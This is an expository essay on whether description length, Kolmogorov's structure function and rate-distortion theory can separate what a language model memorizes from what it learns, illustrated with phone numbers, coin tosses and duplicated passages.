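# Can description length and rate-distortion theory separate what a neural network memorizes from what it learns?

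## What is the difference between storing a text and learning from it, and how can it be counted in bits?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm goes through a collection of examples and adjusts the parameters until the network does well on those examples. A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After training, the parameters carry information about patterns that many examples share, such as grammar, arithmetic or the usual form of a letter. Researchers call learning such patterns generalization. The parameters also carry information about particular examples, sometimes enough to reproduce a passage word for word, and this is memorization. The distinction matters for privacy, copyright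 and any promise to remove someone's data from a model. Information theory, the mathematics of how briefly one can describe data, offers one way to make the distinction precise.

A language model that correctly gives 2 to the power 100 as 1267650600228229401496703205376 may be repeating digits from its training data, or it may have learned to multiply and worked them out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses a training example of this kind to show why a definition of memorization must allow for ordinary competence. A named person's private phone number is different because no rule leads from a name to a number. If the model gives the right ten digits without looking them up and without a hint in the question, it can only have stored them, since a blind guess succeeds once in ten billion tries.

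Those conditions matter in practice. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports on a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls and messages between August and October from strangers looking for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop or a restaurant. Where he could trace the error, Google's Gemini had usually given out his number, and in one case ChatGPT had. Pure chance is a poor explanation for the repetition, but the number could have recurred because it was in training data, because the chatbot found it on a web page while answering, or because it resembles the numbers that a model makes up.

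### Why producing a text does not settle the matter

Morris and colleagues point out that a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any string. The simplest such prompt includes the text and asks the model to repeat it. Researchers therefore usually supply only the opening of a passage and check whether the model continues it exactly. The opening of a long passage has so many possible continuations that an exact match looks like proof that the model was trained on the passage.

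Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested that inference in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model completed exactly when given the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1%. Some of the passages the new models still completed had near-duplicates that the exact filter had missed, so the models had in effect been trained on them. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having been trained on the passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment on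 OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Licence notices and other boilerplate were prominent among the passages that model could complete.

A phrase can also be likely simply because it is common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the opening "The murder was committed by", which a model may well continue with "John Doe", the stock placeholder name. Write *p* for the opening and *s* for the continuation. By Bayes' rule,

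P(*s* | *p*) = P(*s*) × P(*p* | *s*) / P(*p*).

The left side can be large because P(*s*) is large, meaning the continuation is common everywhere, or because the remaining factor is large, meaning the continuation is specifically associated with this opening. Only the second case looks like memorization. In the largest Llama and OPT models that the three researchers examined, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test would label memorized were common ones.

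So a yes-or-no test of whether the model can produce the text is not enough, because we also need to know how likely the text should have been anyway. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) therefore treats memorization as a property of the model's probabilities, meaning that the model places unusually high probability on specific sequences from its training data. Calling a probability "unusually high" requires a comparison, which we measure in bits.

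### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree in advance on four possible messages, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They could use two binary digits for each message, but the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 are shorter on average because the most likely message gets the shortest word. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each message ends. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and each length equals −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the message's probability. This quantity is called the code length, and it increases by one bit when the probability is halved.

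The Kraft inequality limits how many code words can be short. It states that the sum of 2 to the power −(length) over all the words of a prefix code cannot exceed 1. If the sum is already 1, shortening one word means lengthening another, just as raising one probability means lowering others. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) explains that every probability distribution yields a code, and every code whose sum is exactly 1 yields a probability distribution.

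In the four-message example, the average length is 1.75 bits if the messages occur with the stated frequencies. That average is the entropy of the source, H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*). Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that no code of this type has a lower average, and that the best code comes within one bit of it. A code built on the wrong probabilities wastes bits, and its average length is the cross-entropy.

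For a language model, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the code length of a text is the sum of −log₂ *p* over its tokens. Arithmetic coding produces a file of about this length. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with the string AIXI. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The letter A has probability 0.45 and receives the interval from 0 to 0.45. The encoder then divides that interval among the possible second letters, and I receives the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the width of the remaining interval equals the probability of the whole string, and the encoder sends a binary number that identifies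 the interval, here the seven digits 0101010. A narrower interval needs more digits, about −log₂ of its width. The receiver runs the same model, reconstructs the same intervals and recovers the letters. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, give an upper bound of −log₂ *p* + 2 bits for each individual text, where *p* is now the probability of the whole text.

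A good predictor is therefore a good compressor, and not by analogy. The quantity that standard training minimizes, the average of −log *p* over the training text, is the length of the compressed file up to a change of units. The equivalence reaches beyond text, too. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that had trained mainly on text, to compress speech recordings. It shrank them to 16.4% of their original size, while FLAC, a format designed for audio, managed 30.3%. (Neither percentage includes the size of the compressor, which for Chinchilla is enormous.)

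### The shortest description of all

The length of a code always depends on the model as well as the text. The answer to the earlier arithmetic question, 2 to the power 100, has 31 digits. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten digits at every position needs about 3.3 bits per digit, or about 103 bits for the whole number. For 2 to the power 1,000, which has 302 digits, it needs about 1,000 bits. But a program that prints the larger number is only one character longer than a program that prints the smaller one.

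Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, working independently in the 1960s, based a measure of information on this observation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 bits. One consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program prints it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most one string in 1,024 has a description that is ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

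Kolmogorov complexity is the ideal that practical code lengths approximate from above, and no program can compute it for every string. If a compressor shrinks a text to some length, the text's complexity is at most that length plus the size of the decompressor. A failure to shrink the text doesn't show that it is complex, because a better compressor may exist. A theorem by Mazor and colleagues shows how large the gap can be for predictors, assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, there are data sources that some fast compressor shrinks to their entropy, while every fast next-token predictor wastes a number of bits proportional to the length of the data. A language model may therefore fail to compress a text that follows a rule.

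### Fifty-five bits

Code length puts a number on the comparison that the completion tests leave out. Suppose a general model of English that has never seen a particular sentence assigns it a probability of about one in a billion billion, or 60 bits. A second model, whose training data included the sentence, assigns it a probability of 1 in 32, or 5 bits. The 55-bit difference is specific to the second model's training.

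The saved bits need not all come from the sentence itself. If the training data also held a hundred documents on the same subject, some of the saving may reflect vocabulary and facts that those documents share. The difference depends just as much on the general model. If a stronger general model that has learned the subject needs only 20 bits to encode the sentence, the difference falls to 15, although the trained model has not changed.

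This subtraction distinguishes the two opening cases. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to encode under any general model, however capable, because it has no pattern to exploit. A model that gives the number with near certainty therefore holds about 33 bits that it can only have got from data containing the number. The digits of 2 to the power 100 take 103 bits under a general model that cannot multiply and almost none under one that can, so a correct answer is no evidence of memorization when the general model can multiply. Morris and colleagues build their formal definition of unintended memorization on this kind of subtraction, with a reference model in place of the general one.

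### Paying for the model

The calculation so far left out the bits needed to describe the model, because sender and receiver each had a copy. If the receiver has no copy, the sender must transmit the model first and then the data, encoded with the model's help. This is a two-part code, and its total length is L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the model, or hypothesis, H, and L(D | H) is the number of bits that describe the data D once the receiver has H.

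Another of Grünwald's strings has 10,000 bits, with about four times as many zeros as ones. A two-part code can describe it in well under 10,000 bits by giving first the number of ones, which takes 14 bits, and then their positions, which takes about 7,200. The proportion of ones is a regularity we would expect in further data from the same source, while their positions are accidents of this string.

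The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the model that makes this sum shortest. For example, some polynomial of degree *n* − 1 or less passes through all *n* points on a graph. The second part of the sum, which records the errors, then shrinks to nearly nothing, but the polynomial's many coefficients make the first part long, and it usually predicts new points badly. A straight line takes few bits to describe but may leave large errors to record. The shortest total tends to lie between these extremes, so MDL penalizes a model for merely recording its data.

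Under this rule, compressing a file with a large network can make it longer. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. But at two bytes per parameter, the model itself takes up 14 gigabytes, and including this first part brings the total to 1,408.9% of the original size. A gigabyte of text is far too little to offset the size of the model. The sender can avoid most of the added length by transmitting the training program instead of the parameters, but the receiver must then repeat the training.

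Memorization cannot be read directly from the two parts, because all of a network's parameters belong to the first part, including any phone numbers they contain. When a network stores a phone number, roughly 33 bits move from the second part to the first, and the total barely changes. Minimizing the total therefore does not by itself identify which bits of the model describe regularity. Finding that boundary requires measuring how much of the data stays unexplained at each level of model complexity, as Kolmogorov's structure function does.

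### What a clean split would have to deliver

If bits are to separate memorized content from learned patterns, the parts should add up to the whole. Entropy meets this requirement, since the entropy of two things together equals the entropy of one plus the uncertainty that remains in the other once the first is known. Memorization does not always meet it. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent examples, the amounts memorized about single texts add up to no more than the amount memorized about the dataset. The amounts for single texts can all be zero even when the amount for the dataset is not. If a network retains only the digit-by-digit sum, without carrying, of two random ten-digit numbers, the sum reveals nothing about either number alone, so the count for each is zero. But anyone who has one of the numbers can use the sum to recover the other, so the count for the pair is 33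 bits.

The answer should also not depend on who measures. Kolmogorov complexity meets this requirement for long strings, because changing the programming language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That constant is negligible for a gigabyte of data, but for a 60-bit sentence it can exceed the quantity being measured. Grünwald lists this arbitrariness on small samples as one of two reasons why the ideal theory is not directly usable. The other is that Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed. Practical estimates replace the choice of programming language with the choice of a reference model, which can change the result substantially, as the drop from 55 bits to 15 shows.

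Finally, the measure should apply to a single text as well as to a dataset. Entropy does not apply to a single text, because it describes a source rather than any one of its outputs. As Grünwald and Vitányi observe, a source that only ever sends one of two books has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long and intricate the books are. Kolmogorov found the probabilistic definition convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubted that it could measure the information in a novel. Someone who wants to know whether a model holds her phone number is likewise asking about one string, and an average over all the numbers in the training data would not answer her question.

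## Can an ideal two-part code separate regularity from noise?

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed an answer for single strings at a conference in Tallinn in 1973, but the only written record he left is a short abstract from 1974. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs the idea from the abstract, a photograph of his blackboard and other people's accounts. His proposal is an ideal two-part code because the model can be anything a program can print, however long the program takes.

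A model here is a finite set S of strings that includes the string *x*. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of S and then stops. A receiver who has this list needs only the position of *x* in it, which takes log₂|S| bits to encode, where |S| is the number of members. The total length of the two-part code is therefore K(S) + log₂|S|.

It makes little difference whether the model is a set of strings or a probability distribution. If a distribution gives *x* the probability *p*, at most 1/*p* strings can have a probability that high, so picking out *x* from the set of those strings takes about −log₂ *p* bits. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) show in *Algorithmic statistics* that replacing the distribution with the set adds only a number of bits logarithmic in the length of the string.

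### The structure function

Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest index available for a given outlay on the model:

h_x(*a*) = min { log₂|S| : S contains *x* and K(S) ≤ *a* }.

Here *a* is the maximum number of bits for describing the model, and h_x(*a*) is the number of bits still needed to specify the data *x* using the best model within that limit.

The set and the index together describe *x* completely, so their combined length cannot fall more than a constant below K(*x*), the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*. Apart from that constant, the graph of h_x(*a*) against *a* therefore stays on or above the line K(*x*) − *a*, called the sufficiency line. Where the graph reaches this line, the two-part code is as short as any description of *x* can be, and the set is a sufficient statistic. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. Its complexity is called the sophistication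 of *x*, a term from work by Koppel in 1988. On this account, sophistication is the amount of pattern in *x*, and the index holds the noise.

The curve falls by at least about one bit for every bit added to the budget, because one extra bit in the model can specify which half of the list contains *x*. So once the curve reaches the line, it stays there.

The function h_x(*a*) also limits how well *x* can be predicted. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that it equals, up to logarithmic terms, the smallest code length that any next-bit predictor of complexity at most *a* gives to *x*. A set S containing *x* can be turned into a predictor by taking the members that agree with *x* so far and using the share of them that continue with a 1 as the probability of a 1. The probabilities this predictor gives to the bits of *x* multiply to 1/|S|.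 In the other direction, a predictor defines the set of all strings of the same length as *x* to which it gives a code length of at most *m* bits. Their probabilities sum to at most 1, so there are at most 2 to the power *m* of them.

A language model with an *a*-bit description therefore cannot encode a text in fewer bits than the text's structure function at *a*, up to those logarithmic terms. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) considers the function for this reason and examines the question of what structure in data would make its curve follow a power law.

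### A thousand bits with a hundred ones

Suppose *x* has 1,000 bits, of which 100 are ones in no discernible order. The set of all 1,000-bit strings takes very few bits to describe, but the index that identifies *x* within it takes 1,000 bits. The set of 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones is much smaller, so the index takes only about 464 bits. Describing this set requires little more than the numbers 1,000 and 100. If we allow 30 bits for that, the total is 494 bits. For nearly all such strings, no program is much shorter than this, because there are far fewer short programs than strings.

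The set whose only member is *x* needs no bits for the index, but describing the set means describing *x*, which again takes about 494 bits. Many sets fall between these extremes. For example, if 50 of the ones are in the first half of *x*, the set could contain every string that shares that first half and has 100 ones in total. Describing this set takes about 264 bits and the index takes 230, so the total is still 494.

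Total length, which MDL minimizes, therefore does not distinguish a model that states a proportion from one that stores the string. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi point out in *Algorithmic Statistics* that the set containing only the string always gives a two-part code as concise as the shortest program. Only requiring the simplest sufficient set rules out pure storage, here by selecting the 30-bit model over the 494-bit one. Each bit beyond the first 30 in a sufficient model records one bit of noise.

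The simplest sufficient set also fits *x* well, so minimality is more than a tie-break. Vereshchagin and Vitányi measure fit by the randomness deficiency, log₂|S| − K(*x* | S), where K(*x* | S) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* from a list of the members of S. A deficiency near zero means that *x* is a typical member of the set, with no simple feature that distinguishes it from most of the others. Our *x* has a deficiency of more than 500 bits in the set of all 1,000-bit strings, because only 100 of its bits are ones, but it has almost no deficiency in the set of 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones.

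Vereshchagin and Vitányi's central theorem is that the height of the curve above the sufficiency line equals, within logarithmic terms, the smallest deficiency that any model within the budget achieves. The shortest code at a given budget therefore also yields a model that fits as well as possible. But a model can fit well without giving a short code. Semenov and colleagues give the example of a set containing only two unrelated random strings, *x* and *y*, each of *n* bits. The string *x* is a perfectly typical member of this set, but the set takes about 2*n* bits to describe, twice as many as *x* itself.

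### A passage that occurs twice

Training data contains many duplicates, and the shortest two-part code may store a repeated passage in the model even if the passage is random. Suppose a random 500-bit passage occurs *m* times in a dataset. Writing it out each time takes 500*m* bits. Storing it once in the model and using a 20-bit pointer at each occurrence takes 500 + 20*m* bits. If the passage occurs once, writing it out is shorter (500 bits against 520), so it stays in the data part. If it occurs twice, storing it is shorter (540 bits against 1,000), so it belongs in the model. A random ten-digit phone number, which takes 33 bits to write out, moves into the model at its third occurrence (93 bits against 99).

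MDL therefore counts verbatim duplicates as structure. Choosing the smallest model that achieves the shortest total code length does not change this, because removing the passage from the model makes the total longer. This classification is defensible, since repetition is a regularity of the dataset and the passage may well appear again in further data from the same source. But privacy depends on a different distinction. A model that stores a phone number found on three web pages has still memorized a fact about one person.

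Whether a repeated passage counts as structure or noise also depends on which models the code may use. The calculation above assumes that the code handles each occurrence separately with a fixed model, much as a trained network does with separate documents. Kolmogorov's sets instead describe the whole dataset at once. One such set contains all datasets in which *some* 500-bit passage occurs twice. This set is simple to describe, and the index then gives the passage's wording once, along with its two positions. The total is again about 540 bits, plus a few for the model, so minimality selects this simpler set. The repetition now counts as structure and the wording as noise. Two reasonable versions of the two-part code therefore disagree about the passage itself, which is the part that matters to someone worried about memorization.

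### Limits on finding the boundary

No program can compute the structure function for every string, though a program can approach it from above. Such a program runs all programs of at most *a* bits side by side, one step at a time. Whenever one of them prints a set that contains *x* and stops, it compares the size of that set with the smallest found so far and keeps the smaller. The smallest size eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell when that has happened, because a program that is still running might still print a smaller set.

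Sophistication is even harder to approximate. It depends on where the curve meets the sufficiency line, and the line's height depends on K(*x*), which we can also approach only from above. Upper bounds on the curve and on K(*x*) do not give an upper or lower bound on the meeting point. Vitányi proves in *Meaningful Information* that sophistication is not computable. According to *m-sophistication* (2010), no procedure whose estimates only fall or only rise toward its answer can approximate coarse sophistication, a robust variant, even with a very large error allowed. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) adds that, in practice, even a rough estimate requires two linked searches, one over models and one over ways to specify *x* given the model.

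No one can prove that a specific string has high sophistication, although such strings exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces this to Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which says that a formal system can prove lower bounds on complexity only up to some limit. That limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while frontier AI models hold terabytes of information.

The choice of programming language hardly affects K(*x*) for long strings, but it can affect sophistication much more. Any usable definition of sophistication must allow some slack and accept a set as sufficient if its total code length is within *c* bits of K(*x*). *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that changing *c* by a constant can change sophistication drastically. The graph suggests that this can happen when a curve runs for a long stretch just above the sufficiency line, because a few more bits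 of slack then move the point of contact from the end of that stretch to its beginning. Switching languages shifts the quantities by similar amounts, so it can have the same effect.

Coarse sophistication tries to fix this by adding the slack to the score as a penalty, but the result can still change sharply with the penalty's weight. In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) find many of the existing proposals unsound and suggest that an objective measure may be impossible.

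The split between regularity and noise also depends on how the data is encoded. Vereshchagin and Vitányi discuss Osamu Watanabe's suggestion of replacing *x* with its own shortest program. That program is incompressible, so it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, and its structure function drops to the sufficiency line almost at once. By this measure the program is nearly all noise, even though it determines *x* completely. A simple recoding preserves the structure function if it can be applied and reversed on every string. Watanabe's recoding can't be, because many strings are not the shortest program for anything.

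### Curves of every shape

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curve need not have one sharp drop followed by the straight descent, as it does in the example with 100 ones, so the boundary may not be easy to recognize. A curve must start at no more than the length of the string, fall by at least one bit per bit of budget, and reach zero at about K(*x*). Any shape that meets these conditions is the curve of some string, to within an error that is logarithmic for shapes that are simple to describe.

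Some curves therefore drop in several steps. Gács and colleagues observe that the information in a painting could be the scene it represents, the brush strokes or some finer detail. If the curve dropped at each of these levels, each would be a reasonable place to stop. The minimal sufficient statistic lies at the last drop, so it would include the brush strokes. For other strings, the curve stays as high as possible until the model is allowed enough bits to describe the whole string, so no simpler model captures everything regular about the string.

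Kolmogorov called a string "probabilistically random" in a positive sense if its curve reaches the line at a relatively small budget. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) states the same condition in terms of the excess, the curve's height above the line. Strings that no simple model fits well are called non-stochastic, and a counting argument shows that such strings exist.

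Vereshchagin and Shen consider all sets with a description of at most *a* bits and at most 2 to the power *a* + *b* members. There are only about 2 to the power *a* such sets, so if 2*a* + *b* is less than *n*, they cannot cover all strings of *n* bits. Let *u* be the first string they miss. Anyone who has the longest-running program of at most *a* bits that eventually stops can wait for it to finish, list all the sets and find *u*, so the complexity of *u* is little more than *a*. Any set of complexity at most *a* that contains *u* must have more than 2 to the power *a* + *b* members, so *u* is a very atypical member of it, with a deficiency of about *b* bits or more.

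The recipe for *u* relies on knowing which program runs longest before it stops. This is information about the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop, which no algorithm can answer in general. The models also contain this kind of information.

### Models that describe the halting problem

Gács, Tromp and Vitányi found a family of sets that supplies a sufficient statistic for every string while apparently explaining nothing about it. For example, a program might list all strings of complexity at most *k* in the order it discovers them. If the list has 13 strings, which is 1101 in binary, or 8 + 4 + 1, it can be divided into consecutive blocks of 8, 4 and 1. If *x* is the eleventh string, it lies in the block of 4, and that block is its model.

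To print the block, a program needs the first two digits of 1101 and the length of the number. These tell it that the block ends at the twelfth string, so it runs the listing until twelve strings have appeared and prints the last four. A realistic list has roughly 2ᵏ members. If the block has 2ʲ members, describing it takes about *k* − *j* bits and the index of *x* within it takes *j*, for a total of about *k*. When *k* is K(*x*), the block is therefore a sufficient statistic, up to logarithmic terms.

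But the description consists of the leading digits of the number of strings with complexity at most *k*. Anyone who knew the whole number could list these strings until they had them all, and so find out which strings have short programs. No algorithm can do this unaided. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that all such models with descriptions of the same length contain essentially the same information, whichever string they are for. In their example, someone restores two old recordings by separating the music from the scratches. The model should contain the music, but these models could give the same information for both recordings.

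A better sufficient statistic does not avoid the problem when the curve drops steeply just before it meets the line. Every set of minimal complexity at that point carries the same information as the corresponding block, because a short program turns either one into the other. A sensible-looking model can therefore be equivalent, by this standard, to a few digits of the count.

### Flat curves for ordinary data

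The halting sequence records which programs halt. The information it gives about a string *x* is K(*x*) minus the complexity of *x* when the sequence is available. Epstein's *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) uses a theorem by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi to show that the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic is at most this information plus the bits needed to write down K(*x*), up to logarithmic terms. Strings whose models need much of this information are rare outside mathematics.

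For a gigabyte of text, K(*x*) is at most about eight billion, a number of roughly 33 binary digits. If the text shares almost nothing with the halting sequence, its minimal sufficient statistic is therefore tiny. The curve meets the sufficiency line almost immediately and then follows it, so the excess is flat at zero. Epstein calls the structure function itself flat in this case. Nearly everything about the text goes into the index, including its grammar, facts and typing errors. The repeated passage was a small example of this effect. When the available sets are unlimited, there is usually one with a short description that leaves all the interesting content to the index.

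The conclusion depends on real texts sharing little information with the halting sequence. This is a theorem for the output of any program with access to random numbers. Vereshchagin and Shen show that the probability of such a program producing a string with *d* or more bits of information about some fixed target is at most 2 to the power −*d*, up to a constant factor that depends on the program. To extend this to everything in the physical world, Epstein relies on Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate, which is an assumption about nature. Without the postulate, exceptions remain possible, but nobody has offered a reason to expect them among web pages. The theorem would also still cover any text made by people and computers if a program with random numbers could imitate the process that produced it.

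Epstein concludes that separating a string into model and noise requires "substantial limitations on the group of models under consideration". He compares the unrestricted theory with one whose models are Markov chains, which predict each digit from a fixed number of preceding ones. A short program can print a string in which all blocks of a given length occur about equally often. A Markov chain can't capture the pattern in such a string, so its total stays well above K(*x*), and this failure gives information about the string. Epstein regards a class of models as unfalsifiable, in Karl Popper's sense, if it quickly reaches the shortest possible total for every ordinary string, because it can never fail in this way. Practical MDL avoids this defect because it always uses a limited class.

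### Strong models

One way to limit the class is to exclude models that depend on the halting problem. A short program can find the block for *x* by running the listing until *x* appears and then continuing until the block is full, but it never halts if given a string that isn't on the list. Nikolay Vereshchagin therefore defined strong models as those that can be computed from *x* by a short program that halts on every input.

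A program that halts on every input assigns a set to every string. Grouping the strings that receive the same set gives a partition, which divides all strings into cells that do not overlap. Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, credits Alexey Milovanov with observing that strong models are essentially the cells of simple partitions. The set of 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones is such a cell, because counting ones sorts every 1,000-bit string into one of 1,001 cells. The model for *x* now comes from a rule that also classifies every other string, which is closer to what people mean by a pattern.

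The restriction has some of the intended effect. A theorem of Milovanov, presented in the survey by Vereshchagin and Shen, shows that certain strings of length 4*k* have a strong model with a *k*-bit description and a 2*k*-bit index, but that every block from the listing either is not strong or differs substantially from this model in the size of its description or index. Another theorem shows that if a model is strong, sufficient and minimal, a short program that halts on every input can compute it from *any* other sufficient model of the same string. Someone who has removed only part of the noise can therefore reach the minimal model without going back to the data.

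Some strings are "strange", meaning that strong models do much worse on them than unrestricted models do. The gap can be about a third of the string's length. In an example with a gap this large, the minimal sufficient statistic is also about a third as long as the string, so by the theorem on random output such a string almost never arises by chance. Strange strings are therefore a minor worry for ordinary data.

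The flat curves are a greater problem, and requiring models to be strong does not solve it. Any set with a very short description is automatically strong, because a short program that always halts can ignore its input and print the set. The tiny models that leave grammar and facts in the index therefore pass the test. The one-member set also passes, since a trivial program turns any string into the set that contains only that string. Requiring strength rules out some models with the wrong content, but it does not move any content from the noise to the pattern.

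### Models from symmetry

A tighter restriction has to specify which partitions count as patterns, and Banerjee proposes using symmetry to do this. Given a group of transformations of strings, two strings belong to the same cell if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. If the group consists of all ways to reorder the positions, the cell of our 1,000-bit string is exactly the set of 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones, because reordering never changes the number of ones. The model can then naturally be read as treating the proportion of ones as a pattern and their order as accidental.

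The outcome depends on which transformations the theory admits. If it admits every permutation of the set of all *n*-bit strings, every set is a cell of some symmetric partition, and the restriction disappears. Banerjee therefore studies reversible linear transformations, which preserve digit-by-digit sums without carrying. Only 79 of the 255 non-empty sets of three-bit strings are cells of a linear symmetry. For *n* bits, there are at most 2^(*n*⁴ + *n*) such cells, compared with 2^(2ⁿ) arbitrary sets.

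When models are restricted to linear symmetries, the curve can depart from the sufficiency line even for ordinary strings. It lies between K(*x*) − *a* and *n* − *a*, and Banerjee proves that both extremes occur. At the lower extreme, linear symmetry captures everything that unrestricted sets capture. At the upper extreme, some strings have a very simple unrestricted model, but every sufficient symmetric model is nearly as complex as the string itself. A search restricted to linear symmetry could do little better than store such a string verbatim.

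The proof is a counting argument. There are so few symmetric cells that some random choice of about 2 to the power *m* strings has no unusually large overlap with any of them. A program can search for the first such collection, S, so S has a short description. S is therefore a simple model for a typical member. But a symmetric cell that contains this member gives almost no help in describing it unless the cell's own description is nearly as long as the string's.

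The argument applies beyond symmetry to any family of partitions that a program can check and whose number of cells is at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in *n*. Banerjee summarizes the result by saying that any space of symmetry hypotheses small enough to search is also small enough to miss simple structure. The paper includes algorithms for searching for symmetric models but no experiments with them. A successful search gives only an upper bound on the curve, and an unsuccessful one shows that the string has little linear symmetry but doesn't show that the string is random.

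The same argument should apply to neural networks of a fixed size, if we treat each setting of the parameters as one model and turn it into a set in the way described earlier. Restricting computing time instead of the form of the model also makes some patterns unavailable. In either case, the division between regularity and noise depends on the class of models. Almost all of an ordinary text counts as noise if there is no restriction. But a restricted network may have to store bits that a richer class of models would derive from a rule, and a measurement on that network would record them as memorized.

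## What does allowing errors add?

The codes considered so far reproduce their data exactly, but networks seldom do. A model may retain the facts on a page but not the wording, or a phone number with one digit wrong. Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives how many bits a description needs when some error is acceptable.

Write X for the data, X′ for its reconstruction and d(X, X′) for the distortion, a number that measures how bad the reconstruction is. The mutual information I(X; X′) is the entropy of X minus the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows X′. The rate-distortion function is

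R(D) = min { I(X; X′) : the average of d(X, X′) is at most D },

where the minimum covers every way of producing X′ from X, including random ones. Shannon proved that *n* independent draws from a source need at least *n*R(D) bits, and that codes for long sequences can come as close to this as one likes.

An exact record of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes 1,000 bits. If 11% of the tosses may be wrong, R(D) is 1 − H(0.11) bits per toss, where H(0.11) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time. That entropy is almost exactly half a bit, so about 500 bits are enough. Sending 780 of the tosses and having the receiver guess the other 220 also gives about 110 errors, but takes 280 more bits.

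In the better code, the sender and receiver share a list of about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings, and the sender transmits the position of a listed string close to the data, which takes about 500 bits. Every string of 1,000 bits has about 2⁵⁰⁰ neighbours that differ from it in at most 110 places, so a well-spread list of about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings can include a neighbour of each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The neighbourhoods overlap, so the list has to be somewhat longer, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that this adds only a logarithmic number of bits to the message. A model that gets 89% of a random string right may therefore hold only about half of the string's information.

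### Which errors count

Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe choosing a distortion measure as selecting which aspects of the data are relevant. A measure for text could allow no differences, so that only the exact wording counts. It could instead be edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or change, which makes a near-verbatim copy almost as good as the original. Or it could be zero whenever two texts state the same facts. Under this last measure, if a sentence takes 60 bits to encode and about a million equally likely sentences state the same facts, the facts take about 40 bits and the 20 bits that select the wording count as noise.

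These measures can disagree even about a very short string. Only 91 ten-digit numbers differ from a given phone number in at most one digit, so allowing one wrong digit saves no more than about 6.5 of the 33 bits. A model with the remaining 27 bits has nearly the whole number if we count wrong digits, but dialing its version may reach the wrong person.

### One string at a time

Shannon's function describes a source, so it has the limitation that entropy has for a single novel or phone number. The version for an individual string *x* replaces mutual information with Kolmogorov complexity:

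r_x(D) = min { K(*y*) : d(*x*, *y*) ≤ D }.

Kolmogorov's structure function is a special case. If the reconstruction is a set S that contains *x*, and the distortion is log₂|S|, the length of the index of *x* in S, then the graph of r_x is the graph of the structure function with its axes exchanged.

Other distortion measures allow fewer sets. If distortion is the share of wrong bits, each model is a ball, the set of all strings within some distance of a centre *y*. Epstein found that separating a string into model and noise requires a limit on the class of models, and here that limit follows from deciding which errors matter. Vereshchagin and Vitányi extend their earlier theorem on fit to cover balls, showing that the simplest ball of a given size containing *x* is also, up to logarithmic terms, the one in which *x* is most typical. So if someone flips random bits in a simple string, the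 simplest string within the right distance of the result is a good candidate for the original.

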